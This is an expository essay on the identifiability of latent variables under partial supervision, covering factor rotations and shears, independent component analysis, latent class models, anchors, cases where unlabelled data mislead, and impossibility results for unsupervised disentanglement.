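# Partial supervision and the identifiability of latent variables

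## Latent variables, labels and what it means to identify something

In supervised learning, an engineer trains a model to reproduce the recorded answers in a set of examples. The trained model usually also computes quantities for which no answers were recorded. For example, a network that names animals in photographs computes thousands of internal numbers to produce each name, and researchers would like to read some of them as measurements of things the names leave out, such as the animal's size or distance from the camera. Whether training on the names determines what these other numbers mean is a question of *identifiability*, a subject that economists and statisticians developed decades before anyone trained such a network.

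Suppose each picture in a collection shows one white square or disc on a black background, and the shapes vary in width and horizontal position. A network trained with only the labels "square" and "disc" learns to name every shape correctly, including those in new pictures. Someone then asks whether its hidden layer represents size.

The word attached to each picture is a *label*, a recorded value that the network learns to match. Width and position are *latent variables*, which shape the data but must be inferred because nobody recorded them. The *generator* is the function that turns shape, width and position into pixels. The network works in the opposite direction. Its *encoder* turns a picture into a vector of internal activations, the *representation*, and its *prediction head* turns that vector into one of the two words.

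Suppose the representation has two coordinates and the head reads only the first, a score for squareness. The second coordinate equals the shape's width in network A, its position in network B, and zero for every picture in network C. All three networks give the same word for every possible picture, so perfect accuracy is no evidence about which one the engineer has. An exact theorem covers which properties of a hidden layer the predictions determine, and the content of an unread coordinate is not one of them. The engineer could open the network and compare its coordinates with measured widths, but those measurements are a new kind of data, which training never used.

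### Identifiability and observational equivalence

The standard definitions come from Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. A *structure* $S$ consists of a probability distribution for the latent variables and the relationships that produce the observed variables $y$ from them. Every structure generates exactly one distribution of observed variables, $H(y \mid S)$. A *model*, in their usage, is a set of structures: those the investigator is prepared to allow. Two structures are *observationally equivalent* when

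$$H(y \mid S) = H(y \mid S^*) \quad \text{for all } y,$$

and a characteristic of a structure is *identifiable* when it has the same value in every allowed structure that is equivalent to that one. Put differently, all allowed models that fit the observed distribution perfectly agree about it. Networks A, B and C are observationally equivalent as far as pictures and words go. They agree on the verdict "square" or "disc", which is therefore identifiable, and they disagree on the second coordinate, which is not.

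Whether a parameter can be identified depends on which structures the investigator allows, and sometimes on the data as well. Koopmans and Reiersol begin with two quantities on a straight line, $\eta_2 = \alpha + \beta\eta_1$, each measured with a normally distributed error. If $\eta_1$ is also normal, five numbers determine the whole observed distribution (two means, two variances and a covariance). Any slope $\beta$ can reproduce them, provided that $\eta_1$ varies little enough and the errors, which may be correlated, account for the remaining variance and covariance. If $\eta_1$ is skewed, only one slope is possible. Normal errors contribute nothing to the third-order cumulants $\kappa_{rs}$ of the two measurements, which measure asymmetry, so $\beta = \kappa_{21}/\kappa_{30}$. Assumptions can therefore make a parameter identifiable, but Koopmans and Reiersol warn investigators against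 choosing them for that purpose and say that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject.

More data of the same kind cannot fix a failure of identifiability. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divides inference into two steps, from the observations to their distribution and from that distribution to the structure behind it. Overfitting is a problem in the first step. The model fits accidents of a small sample and becomes less accurate on fresh pictures, and training on more pictures fixes this. In an optimisation failure, training stops short of the best available fit, and a better procedure would lower the loss. A failure of identifiability belongs to Koopmans's second step and remains even with an infinite sample and a perfect optimiser. The usual diagnostics don't detect it, since A, B and C have the same loss as one another on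 both training and fresh pictures.

*Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere in models that place few restrictions on how the latent variables are distributed. It also proves that the range of parameters compatible with the observed distribution shrinks like $\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$ as the number $p$ of observed variables grows, which is faster than any power of $1/p$. With many different measurements of each subject, the remaining ambiguity can therefore be too small to matter for estimation.

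For some purposes, the ambiguity is harmless however large it is. Koopmans and Reiersol point out that prediction "without change in structure" needs only the relations among observed variables, which are always identifiable. An engineer who wants to apply the label "square" to more pictures from the same source can ignore the second coordinate. The ambiguity matters when the source changes, or when somebody relies on the hidden quantity itself. The encyclopedia article *Statistical Identifiability* describes how investigators concluded from accident counts that some people are accident-prone. Counts per person often follow a negative binomial distribution, and the investigators mistakenly believed that only a mixture of people with different fixed risks could produce it. A population of equally careful people can also produce it if each accident raises the chance of the next.

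Economists met the problem early because their data record prices and quantities but not the behaviour of buyers and sellers that produces them. Psychologists met it when they tried to infer mental abilities from test scores. Philosophers study a broader problem, the underdetermination of theory by evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine. Its textbook example is a shopper who spent 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves several combinations possible. More evidence can resolve some underdetermination, but some would remain even with all possible evidence. In Newton's mechanics, for example, no measurement made inside a universe can show whether it is at rest or drifting at constant speed. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin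 replied that such equivalences often last only until somebody builds a new instrument. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the claim that evidence underdetermines every theory rests on an impoverished account of induction. Identifiability results mostly avoid this dispute because each concerns a stated set of models and a stated list of observed variables, so it can be proved or refuted.

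### A ladder of results

Most theorems guarantee only *identifiability up to a transformation*, meaning that the learned representation matches the latent variables except for a transformation of a stated type. How useful this is depends on the type. In the examples below, a shape has width $s$ and position $p$, both positive and in centimetres, and the learned coordinates are $z_1$ and $z_2$.

With exact recovery, $z_1 = s$ and $z_2 = p$, so a user can read centimetres directly from the network. This is rare without labels because images alone don't determine the unit of measurement.

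Recovery up to reordering and rescaling might give $z_1 = -3p$ and $z_2 = 2s$. Each coordinate still depends on only one variable, so a user can change the width of a shape without moving it, or tell that one shape is twice as wide as another. The user cannot tell from the network alone which coordinate is the width, what its unit is, or whether larger numbers mean "further right" or "further left". For a latent variable with a few discrete values, the equivalent is identifiability up to label swapping, as defined in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026). A user can learn from the data that there are two groups and who is in each, but not which name belongs to which group.

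Rescaling each variable separately and nonlinearly loses more information. Let $z_1 = s^3$ and $z_2 = \log p$. Widths of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 8 and 27. A user can still rank shapes by width, once it is settled which end is "wide", and can still vary one property while holding the other fixed. But the coordinates no longer preserve spacing, so the user can't tell from them whether one shape is twice as wide as another or halfway between two others.

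Under *linear identifiability* the coordinates are an unknown invertible linear mixture of the variables, for example $z_1 = s + p$ and $z_2 = s - p$. A weighted sum recovers each variable, such as the width $s = (z_1 + z_2)/2$. Given some pictures of known width, a user can fit the weights and then calculate the width in any other picture. But the user cannot treat a single coordinate as a concept, because raising $z_1$ by 1 while holding $z_2$ fixed widens the shape by half a centimetre and also shifts it by half a centimetre. This level is not simply worse than the previous one, since a linear map preserves even spacing, which is distorted when each variable is rescaled separately.

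In the worst case, no method can recover the latent variable. Suppose a camera photographs squares of unknown width $s$ from an unknown distance $d$, so that each square appears in the picture with width $s/d$. A 2-metre square at 10 metres and a 4-metre square at 20 metres produce the same picture, and no processing of the pictures can tell them apart without more information about widths or distances. The ratio $s/d$ is still identifiable, which is enough for some tasks.

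The difference between recovering variables up to a linear map and recovering them more exactly matters in practice to people who try to control language models. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The sentences in the study were labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The features were scored in four ways: whether a classifier can recover each concept at all, whether a very simple classifier can, whether each feature serves only one concept, and whether each concept sits in only one feature. Perfect scores on the first two mean recovery up to a linear map, and perfect scores on all four mean recovery up to order and sign. The autoencoders did well on the first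 three and poorly on the last, with each concept generally spread over about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues found that pushing up the best feature for a concept also changed other concepts, although those scores had suggested that it might change the intended concept too little but would leave the others alone. Averaged over features, the intended change was 0.25 to 0.84 times the sum of the unintended changes to other concepts, depending on the autoencoder, the language model and how strongly the concepts were correlated in training. This does not contradict the theory, since the features never reached the top of the ladder, but it is a reason to test control directly rather than infer it from how well features correlate with concepts.

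### Two kinds of partial supervision

*Partial supervision* is training in which only some examples, or only some variables, carry labels. These two cases are very different. With a collection of 100,000 pictures, for example, one team might measure shape, width and position in 1,000 pictures chosen at random, while another records the shape in all 100,000 but never measures width.

The first team has labels for every variable on some of its pictures. A thousand labelled pictures may be too few to learn from, but the team can fix this by measuring more, because each measured picture is an observation of the relation it wants to learn. Its difficulty therefore lies in Koopmans's first step. This holds only because the team chose the pictures at random. If it had measured only the pictures that are easy to measure, perhaps those with large shapes, its labels would not determine the relation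 for small shapes, and measuring more large shapes would not help.

The second team labels some variables in every example but never labels width, however many pictures it collects. It can learn about width only from the pictures themselves and from assumptions about how they arise. Koopmans and Reiersol compare two linear problems of the form $y = \Pi z + v$, with $y$ observed and $v$ latent, that differ only in whether $z$ is recorded. In their economic example, the investigator records $z$, which automatically makes the coefficients $\Pi$ identifiable. In their example from psychological testing, $z$ is latent, and replacing $\Pi$ with $\Pi M$ and $z$ with $M^{-1}z$ gives an equally good account for any invertible matrix $M$.

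Labels on one variable can still make some of the others identifiable. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) compares classes of examples and proves that concepts which vary enough across the classes are identifiable, while concepts that similar classes share remain unidentifiable. Perfect correlation is the extreme case. If every square in the collection is large and every disc is small, "square" and "large" coincide, and Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two such concepts without further assumptions. A couple of small squares would make separating them possible in principle.

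The second team might then add a few measurements to its shape labels, using the ladder to estimate how many it needs. Suppose its representation has a thousand coordinates and no noise. If the representation matches the latent variables up to order and scale, two pictures of known width are normally enough, because only one coordinate will change in the same ratio as the width. If it matches up to a linear map, the team needs about a thousand such pictures, one for each unknown weight. If it matches up to order and a separate nonlinear rescaling of each variable, the team needs enough pictures to trace a curve. If the representation has discarded width, as network C has, measurements will show that width is missing but can't recover it.

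### Agreement between networks and agreement with the world

Training does not pick among equally good solutions at random. The architecture and the training procedure favour some over others, a preference that goes by the name of *inductive bias*, and two training runs may well arrive at the same representation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate that kind of agreement from agreement with the truth. Write $f$ and $f'$ for any two encoders that achieve the lowest possible expected loss, $u$ for the true latent variables, and $h$ for a transformation of the permitted type, such as a linear map. *Statistical identifiability* requires that some $h$ satisfies

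$$\lVert f - h \circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon$$

for every such pair. *Structural identifiability* requires $\lVert h \circ f - u \rVert \le \epsilon$ for every such encoder. (The second term has an older, related use: *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) asks when measurements of a system's inputs and outputs reveal its internal couplings.) Encoders that all match the truth up to a linear map also match one another up to a linear map. The converse fails.

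If every training run on the squares and discs yields the same coordinate, equal to the number of white pixels, that coordinate still does not measure width. A disc covers only about 79 per cent of the area of a square of the same width, so the coordinate ranks some discs below narrower squares. A researcher who compares ten of the networks may nevertheless take the perfect agreement between them as confirmation that the coordinate measures width.

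Nelson and colleagues give a simpler example from ordinary statistics, fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The model is *misspecified*, meaning that no member of the family matches the true distribution. If the truth is $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone who fits a line by least squares to enough data will get $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$. This line is statistically identifiable, even though it gives the wrong value of $y$ for nearly every $x$.

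Showing that networks agree with the world, and not only with each other, requires an assumption about the generator. For their own result, Nelson and colleagues assume, roughly, that distances between pictures reflect distances between the latent variables behind them. Pictures of a square of fixed width satisfy this assumption, because sliding the square a millimetre to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever it started, so equal steps in position make equal changes in the picture. If the width also varies, the assumption holds only approximately, because moving a wide square changes more pixels per millimetre than moving a narrow one. Anyone can check this by hand because the generator is known. The generator for photographs of animals is unknown, and Nelson and colleagues name the difficulty of testing such assumptions on real data as the main limitation of their work.

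## Linear factor models and mixtures with some labels

Identifiability is easiest to study when the generator is linear. Suppose each example is a list of $p$ measurements $x$, which depend on $d$ latent factors $z$:

$$x = Az + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim N(0, I_d), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I_p).$$

The factors are independent standard Gaussian variables. Raising factor $j$ by one unit adds column $j$ of the matrix $A$ to the measurements. The noise $\varepsilon$ is isotropic, meaning it is equally large in every direction. We also assume that there are more measurements than factors and that no column of $A$ is a linear combination of the others. Psychologists use models of this kind to explain scores on many tests in terms of a few abilities.

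### Rotations

Because $x$ is Gaussian with mean zero, its covariance matrix contains everything that the data can reveal:

$$\Sigma = AA^\top + \sigma^2 I_p.$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is identifiable because it is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Subtracting $\sigma^2 I$ from $\Sigma$ leaves $AA^\top$, which does not determine $A$. If $R$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection), then $(AR)(AR)^\top = ARR^\top A^\top = AA^\top$, so $AR$ fits exactly as well as $A$, with new factors $R^\top z$ that are again independent standard Gaussians. Only matrices of this form fit equally well. Any matrix that gives the same $AA^\top$ has the same column space as $A$, so it equals $AM$ for some invertible $M$, and $AMM^\top A^\top = AA^\top$ implies $MM^\top = I$.

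Take three tests: vocabulary, jigsaw puzzles, and assembling furniture from written instructions. Two equally good accounts of the scores are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad AR = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under $A$, people have a verbal ability and a spatial ability, and the furniture test needs both. Under $AR$, they have one general ability that helps with all three tests, plus a leaning towards puzzles and away from words that doesn't affect their furniture test score. We can't tell which account is right from test scores, however many we collect. Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2015) remark in *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* that non-identifiability has prompted many critiques of factor analysis, because it makes the learned factors hard to interpret.

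A rotation in $d$ dimensions has one angle for each pair of factors, $d(d-1)/2$ in all. With five factors there are ten continuous freedoms.

Now suppose somebody records $k$ of the factors in every example. Write $z_I$ for the labelled factors, $z_U$ for the unlabelled ones, and $A_I$ and $A_U$ for the matching columns of $A$. Since the factors are independent and have unit variance, $\mathbb{E}[x z_I^\top] = A_I$, so a regression of the measurements on the labels recovers those $k$ columns exactly, including their signs. What remains after subtracting the labelled factors' contribution is

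$$x - A_I z_I = A_U z_U + \varepsilon,$$

with covariance $A_U A_U^\top + \sigma^2 I_p$. This is the original problem with $d-k$ factors, so the data determine $A_U$ up to a rotation of $d-k$ dimensions, which has $(d-k)(d-k-1)/2$ angles. For five factors the count falls from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0 as $k$ goes from 0 to 4. When four factors have labels, the fifth is identifiable although nobody ever recorded it, except that reversing its sign, along with the sign of its column, still changes nothing observable.

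### Shears

Labels on four factors can identify the fifth only because the model declares the factors independent. Suppose instead that labelled and unlabelled factors may be correlated. Choose any matrix $B$ with $d-k$ rows and $k$ columns, and replace $z_U$ with $\tilde z_U = z_U - Bz_I$. Then

$$x = (A_I + A_U B)\,z_I + A_U \tilde z_U + \varepsilon.$$

This change of variables is a shear. It alters neither the measurements nor the labels, so the new model gives them the same joint distribution. But the columns for the labelled factors change from $A_I$ to $A_I + A_U B$, so even the effects of the labelled factors on $x$ are no longer identifiable.

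In the example of the three tests, suppose that verbal ability is labelled and that each extra unit of it goes with half a point more on the jigsaw test. Perhaps verbal ability doesn't help with jigsaws, but people who have more of it also tend to have more spatial ability. Or perhaps the remaining factor is unrelated to verbal ability, and verbal ability itself helps with jigsaws. The two accounts differ by a shear with $B = \tfrac12$. They predict the same scores for new people from the same population, but vocabulary lessons would improve jigsaw scores only under the second account. Economists call this problem omitted-variable bias.

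The shear adds $k(d-k)$ degrees of freedom, one for each entry of $B$. The table gives the total for five factors, under the convention that the unlabelled factors have unit variance and are uncorrelated with one another. The analyst can always restore this convention after a shear by rescaling and remixing the unlabelled factors.

| Factors with labels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
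| Continuous freedoms, all factors independent | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continuous freedoms, unlabelled factors may correlate with labelled ones | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Labelling one factor does not reduce the total in the bottom row at all, since it removes four angles and introduces four shear coefficients.

### Factors that are not Gaussian

If the factors are independent but not Gaussian, the ambiguity about rotation disappears without any labels. A cloud of points with two independent Gaussian coordinates is round, so it looks the same after any rotation. Two independent coordinates spread uniformly between fixed limits instead fill a square. If the square is turned by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. An analyst can therefore find the original axes by searching for coordinates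 that are independent, not just uncorrelated.

Fourth-order cumulants offer one way to search. For a variable with unit variance this cumulant is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the mixture $z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta$ has

$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta).$$

For uniform factors $\kappa = -1.2$, and an equal mixture has only $-0.6$, so the kurtosis is furthest from zero when the mixture consists of a single factor. Koopmans and Reiersol similarly used asymmetry to find the slope of their line. Pierre Comon gave the general result in 1994, in the paper that established *independent component analysis*. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns. Isotropic Gaussian noise doesn't change this result, because the covariance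 matrix determines the noise variance.

If the factors are scaled to unit variance, only their order and signs remain undetermined. For five factors, this reduces a ten-dimensional continuum to $5! \times 2^5 = 3{,}840$ possibilities, and a few labelled examples can normally pick out the right one. But the theorem doesn't rule out the shear, because an investigator who allows the factors to be dependent can't use independence to find them. The theorem also requires the generator to be linear, since independent factors are not enough to identify a general nonlinear one.

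### Classes in place of factors

Many latent variables are categories, such as whether a patient has a disease. In a *latent class model*, each example belongs to one of $r$ classes, and the measurements are independent of one another within each class. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have the disease, and that two tests are each positive for half of the patients and agree on 68 per cent of them. Different pairs of accuracies can produce this same table of results. Both tests may be right 80 per cent of the time, since $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, or one may be right 95 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, since $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.68$.

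Counting parameters shows that the ambiguity is general. The model has one unknown for the share of patients with the disease and two for each test, which are its rates of positive results among the sick and among the healthy. Two tests give five unknowns, but the two-by-two table of their results contains only three independent numbers. Three tests give seven unknowns and $2^3 - 1 = 7$ independent numbers.

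Having at least as many independent numbers in the table as parameters doesn't prove identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite an example that Leo Goodman published in 1974, with three classes and four binary measurements. The model has 14 parameters and the table has 15 independent numbers, but the distributions that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values give the same table. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) describes Goodman's test for this problem. If the matrix of derivatives of the response probabilities with respect to the parameters has full column rank, no nearby parameter values fit equally well, though distant ones might.

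Joseph Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables closes that gap. For measurement $j$, let $M_j$ be the matrix whose $i$th row lists the probabilities of each result in class $i$. Its *Kruskal rank* $I_j$ is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. As Allman and colleagues restate the theorem for latent class models, if every class has positive probability and

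$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the distribution of the three measurements determines the class proportions and all three matrices, up to swapping the names of the classes. With two classes and three binary tests, each Kruskal rank is 2 unless a test gives positive results equally often in both classes. The sum is then 6, exactly what the condition requires. If one test is useless its rank drops to 1, the condition fails, and the clinic is back to two tests.

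Allman and colleagues extend the theorem to longer lists of measurements by sorting them into three bundles and treating each bundle as a single measurement with many possible values. They prove that $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ binary measurements are enough for $r$ classes, which means five for three or four classes and 21 for a thousand. The guarantee is generic, meaning that it can fail only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. It also requires knowing the number of classes in advance.

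For three tests with symmetric errors the solution takes one line. Code the true class $Y$ and each test result $\lambda_j$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $a_j = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_j Y]$, which is twice the accuracy minus one. Independence within classes gives $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = a_i a_j$, and therefore

$$a_1^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}.$$

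Everything on the right-hand side is observable. The square root doesn't determine the sign, because tests that are usually right would produce the same data as tests that are usually wrong if the sick and healthy patients were swapped. Sala, Varma and colleagues (2019) use equations of this type in *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data* to estimate the accuracy of rough labelling rules, such as rules that detect interviews in television news from captions or background pixels. They choose the sign by assuming that the rules do better than chance on average.

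A second population can replace the third test. Suppose two clinics give the same two tests but have different shares of sick patients. An analyst can form a weighted combination of their tables, allowing negative weights, in which the share of sick patients is $\theta$. The covariance between the tests in the combined table is $\theta(1-\theta)\delta_1\delta_2$, where $\delta_j$ is the difference between test $j$'s positive rates in the two classes. The covariance is zero only at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, so adjusting the weights until it vanishes isolates one of the classes. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, prove a general version for many classes, in which only one pair of measurements needs to be independent within each class. They also point out that an analyst can check this independence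 in a recovered class on held-out data.

### A few labels to supply the names

Once unlabelled data have fixed the classes, only a few labels are needed to name them. Suppose the best possible rule for separating two classes errs on 10 per cent of examples, and we have learned its boundary from unlabelled data but don't know which class lies on which side. Without labels, a classifier can only guess, so its expected error is 50 per cent. A labelled example falls on the wrong side of the boundary with probability 0.1, so using one to name the sides gives an expected error of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18 per cent. A majority vote of three labelled examples reduces the error to about 12.2 per cent, and a vote of five reduces it to about 10.7 per cent.

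Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved in the mid-1990s that this decline is exponential in the number of labels. Unlabelled examples improve the estimate of the mixture much more slowly. Cozman and Cohen (2006) summarise the comparison in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* by calling labelled data exponentially more effective at reducing classification error. The result assumes that the mixture is identifiable and correctly modelled.

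Matching clusters to class names can be difficult when the classes are many and similar. *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM* (2006) reports an experiment on messages from five computing newsgroups, with 3,000 unlabelled messages and ten labelled ones. A search method called deterministic annealing found mixtures that fitted the messages better than the standard algorithm's, but it often attached the wrong newsgroup to a cluster, and its accuracy was 51 per cent, compared with 58 for the standard algorithm. Using the ten labels to rename the clusters afterwards raised its accuracy only to 55 per cent, whereas the correct names would have raised it to 67. Anyone who knew a little about computers could have named the clusters correctly from their most typical words, which for one cluster included "apple", "mac" and "powerbook".

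### Anchors

An investigator can sometimes tie each of several latent variables to one observed variable. Halpern and colleagues define an *anchor* for a latent variable as an observed variable that depends on that latent variable and, given its value, is independent of all the other latent variables. In hospital records, an insulin prescription might be an anchor for diabetes.

Anchors show how often latent variables occur together, even when those variables are correlated. Suppose the anchor for one disease appears in 80 per cent of the patients who have it, the anchor for another appears in 50 per cent, and neither appears in patients without its disease. If 4 per cent of patients have both anchors in their records, then $0.04/(0.8 \times 0.5)$, or 10 per cent of patients, have both diseases. With $m$ diseases, the same reasoning gives $2^m$ linear equations for the probabilities of the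 $2^m$ possible combinations.

The calculation requires the rates at which anchors appear, which can be estimated from a few labels. In their emergency-department study, Halpern and colleagues had a physician answer a few questions about each patient, which produced records each labeled for a single condition. They show that a small number of these records is enough to estimate an anchor's rates accurately.

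In the linear model, an anchor for every factor removes both the rotation and the shear. If the jigsaw test depends on spatial ability alone, we can rule out the account in which verbal ability directly helps with jigsaws. Only the scale and sign of each factor remain free. But the expert has to be right about the anchor. If verbal ability does help with jigsaws, the same calculation will attribute its effect to a correlation between the two abilities, and the model will fit the scores just as well.

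### When unlabelled data mislead

Cozman and Cohen constructed a small example in which a false independence assumption makes unlabelled data harmful. The task is to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. In this fictitious population, sex affects the craving, and the craving affects the weight gain. The best rule uses only the craving and is wrong 15 per cent of the time. The investigator knows the true rates of craving among mothers of boys and mothers of girls, but wrongly assumes that craving and weight gain are independent given the baby's sex.

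With enough labelled data, the investigator estimates that 60 per cent of mothers of girls and 25 per cent of mothers of boys gain less than 15 pounds. Both figures are correct, and the resulting classifier makes the same predictions as the best rule despite the false assumption. When nearly all the data are unlabelled, the estimates move to 78 and 7 per cent, and the classifier's error rate rises to 22 per cent. Craving and weight gain are more strongly correlated than the baby's sex can explain, and the model can fit the excess only by exaggerating the effect of sex on weight gain. The wrong estimates reproduce the joint distribution of craving and weight gain exactly, so no check on unlabelled data could show that they are wrong.

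Cozman and Cohen also derive where the estimates end up in general. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples carry labels $y$, maximum likelihood converges to the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x, y \mid \theta)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid \theta)].$$

When the model is correct and identifiable, the true parameters maximise both terms, and unlabelled data can only help in the long run. When the model is incorrect, the terms may have different maxima, and adding unlabelled examples moves the estimate from one towards the other. This can raise or lower the error. In an example with two Gaussian classes, unlabelled data raised the limiting error from 7.4 to 8.1 per cent when the model omitted a positive correlation within one class, but lowered it when the omitted correlation was negative and equally strong. Unlabelled data can also help an incorrect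 model when labels are very scarce, because they make the estimates less variable. On a set of census records, they improved a classifier trained with 30 labels but harmed classifiers trained with more.

The three-test formula is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose three tests are each right 80 per cent of the time, so every $a_j$ is 0.6. If the tests made mistakes independently, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j]$ would be 0.36 for every pair. But if the first two share some of their mistakes, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]$ might rise to 0.60. The formula then overestimates the accuracy of the first two, at about 89 per cent, and underestimates that of the third, at about 73 per cent. Comparing each test with a few known diagnoses would give 80 per cent for all three, apart from sampling error.

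*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data in Method-of-Moments Latent Variable Estimation* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares estimating the accuracies of $m$ noisy sources from labelled examples with estimating them from the sources' agreement on unlabelled ones. When the sources are independent within classes, a label is worth a constant number of unlabelled examples, fewer than five in the paper's simulations. If $d$ pairs of sources have dependencies that the model omits, the unlabelled method has an additional error of order $d/m$ that more unlabelled examples do not reduce. The number of unlabelled examples that one label can replace then grows in proportion to the size of the unlabelled collection. Taking the median of the estimates from all triplets of sources removes the additional error if the dependent pairs are few enough, because most triplets will not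 contain one.

They then tried both methods on film reviews, with sources that output "positive" or "negative" when certain words appeared. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here has a maximum of 100. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, the basic method scored 64.8 and the median correction 68.1. Estimates from 40 labelled reviews scored 64.7, and those from 120 scored 68.9, better than the median correction with 40,000 unlabelled reviews. With 80 or more labels, combining the two kinds of data did better than using either alone, and the score reached 71.0 with 400. With only 40 labels, the combination scored 67.1, worse than the median correction on unlabelled reviews alone.

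## Image generators with one labelled factor

Independent component analysis finds the original axes only when the generator is linear, but the generators of pictures are not linear. Sliding a white square to the right brightens some pixels and darkens others. Sliding it twice as far changes different pixels instead of doubling the first change. Engineers who want to recover width and position from such pictures therefore use a neural network as the generator. They hope to get one input for each property of the picture, so that changing the width input changes only the width. Researchers call such a representation *disentangled*.

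A common tool for this is the *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder summarises each picture in a short list of numbers, called its code, and its generator rebuilds the picture from the code. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt pictures and codes that deviate from a distribution chosen in advance, the *prior*, in which the coordinates are usually independent Gaussian variables.

### Without labels

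Making the latent coordinates independent is not enough to recover the right factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered any latent vector $z$ with two or more independent continuous factors. They proved that infinitely many invertible maps $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet make every coordinate of $f(z)$ depend on every coordinate of $z$. A second generator can take $f(z)$ as its input, undo $f$, and then draw the picture as the first would. The two generators produce the same pictures equally often, but their coordinates control different things.

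The proof constructs such a map. Write $F$ for the function that converts each factor to its percentile, $\Phi$ for the function that does the same for a standard Gaussian variable, and $A$ for an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Then

$$f(z) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\big).$$

$F$ first turns the factors into independent uniform variables, and $\Phi^{-1}$ then turns those into independent Gaussians. The joint distribution of these Gaussians is rotationally symmetric, so $A$ mixes the coordinates without changing it. The last two steps reverse the first two and restore the factors' original distribution.

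For example, a shape whose width is at the 84th percentile and whose position is at the median has Gaussian scores of about 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation changes them to 0.71 and 0.71, which puts both coordinates of the new code at the 76th percentile. A slightly wider shape in the same place would have higher values for both coordinates.

This construction works even for uniform factors, even though a linear method can find their axes. The map first bends their square distribution into a round one, and a nonlinear generator can undo the bending. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published similar results on nonlinear independent component analysis in 1999. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction that mixes every coordinate with every other.

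The theorem applies to arbitrary generators, but real pictures may come from generators with special structure, and a learner whose inductive bias suits that structure could still succeed. To find out whether existing methods had such a bias, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of pictures, mostly of simple shapes, toys and cars. The models all had the same architecture and covered six variants of the variational autoencoder, each of which encourages independent coordinates in a different way. They trained each variant at six strengths of this encouragement and with 50 random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other random parts of training.

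They scored each model on six measures of disentanglement, using the true factors supplied with the collections. One measure, the *mutual information gap*, compares how much information the two most informative coordinates carry about a factor. A large gap means that the factor is encoded mainly in one coordinate.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky seed at a poor setting often beat an unlucky seed at a good one.

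An engineer without labels also cannot tell which seeds produced well-disentangled models. Locatello and colleagues tested the quantities that can be computed from pictures alone, including the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no reliable relation to disentanglement. They then took the setting that had scored best for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model on a new seed. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials when the measure and the pictures stayed the same, 59.3 per cent when only the pictures changed, and 54.9 per cent when both changed, which is barely better than choosing at random.

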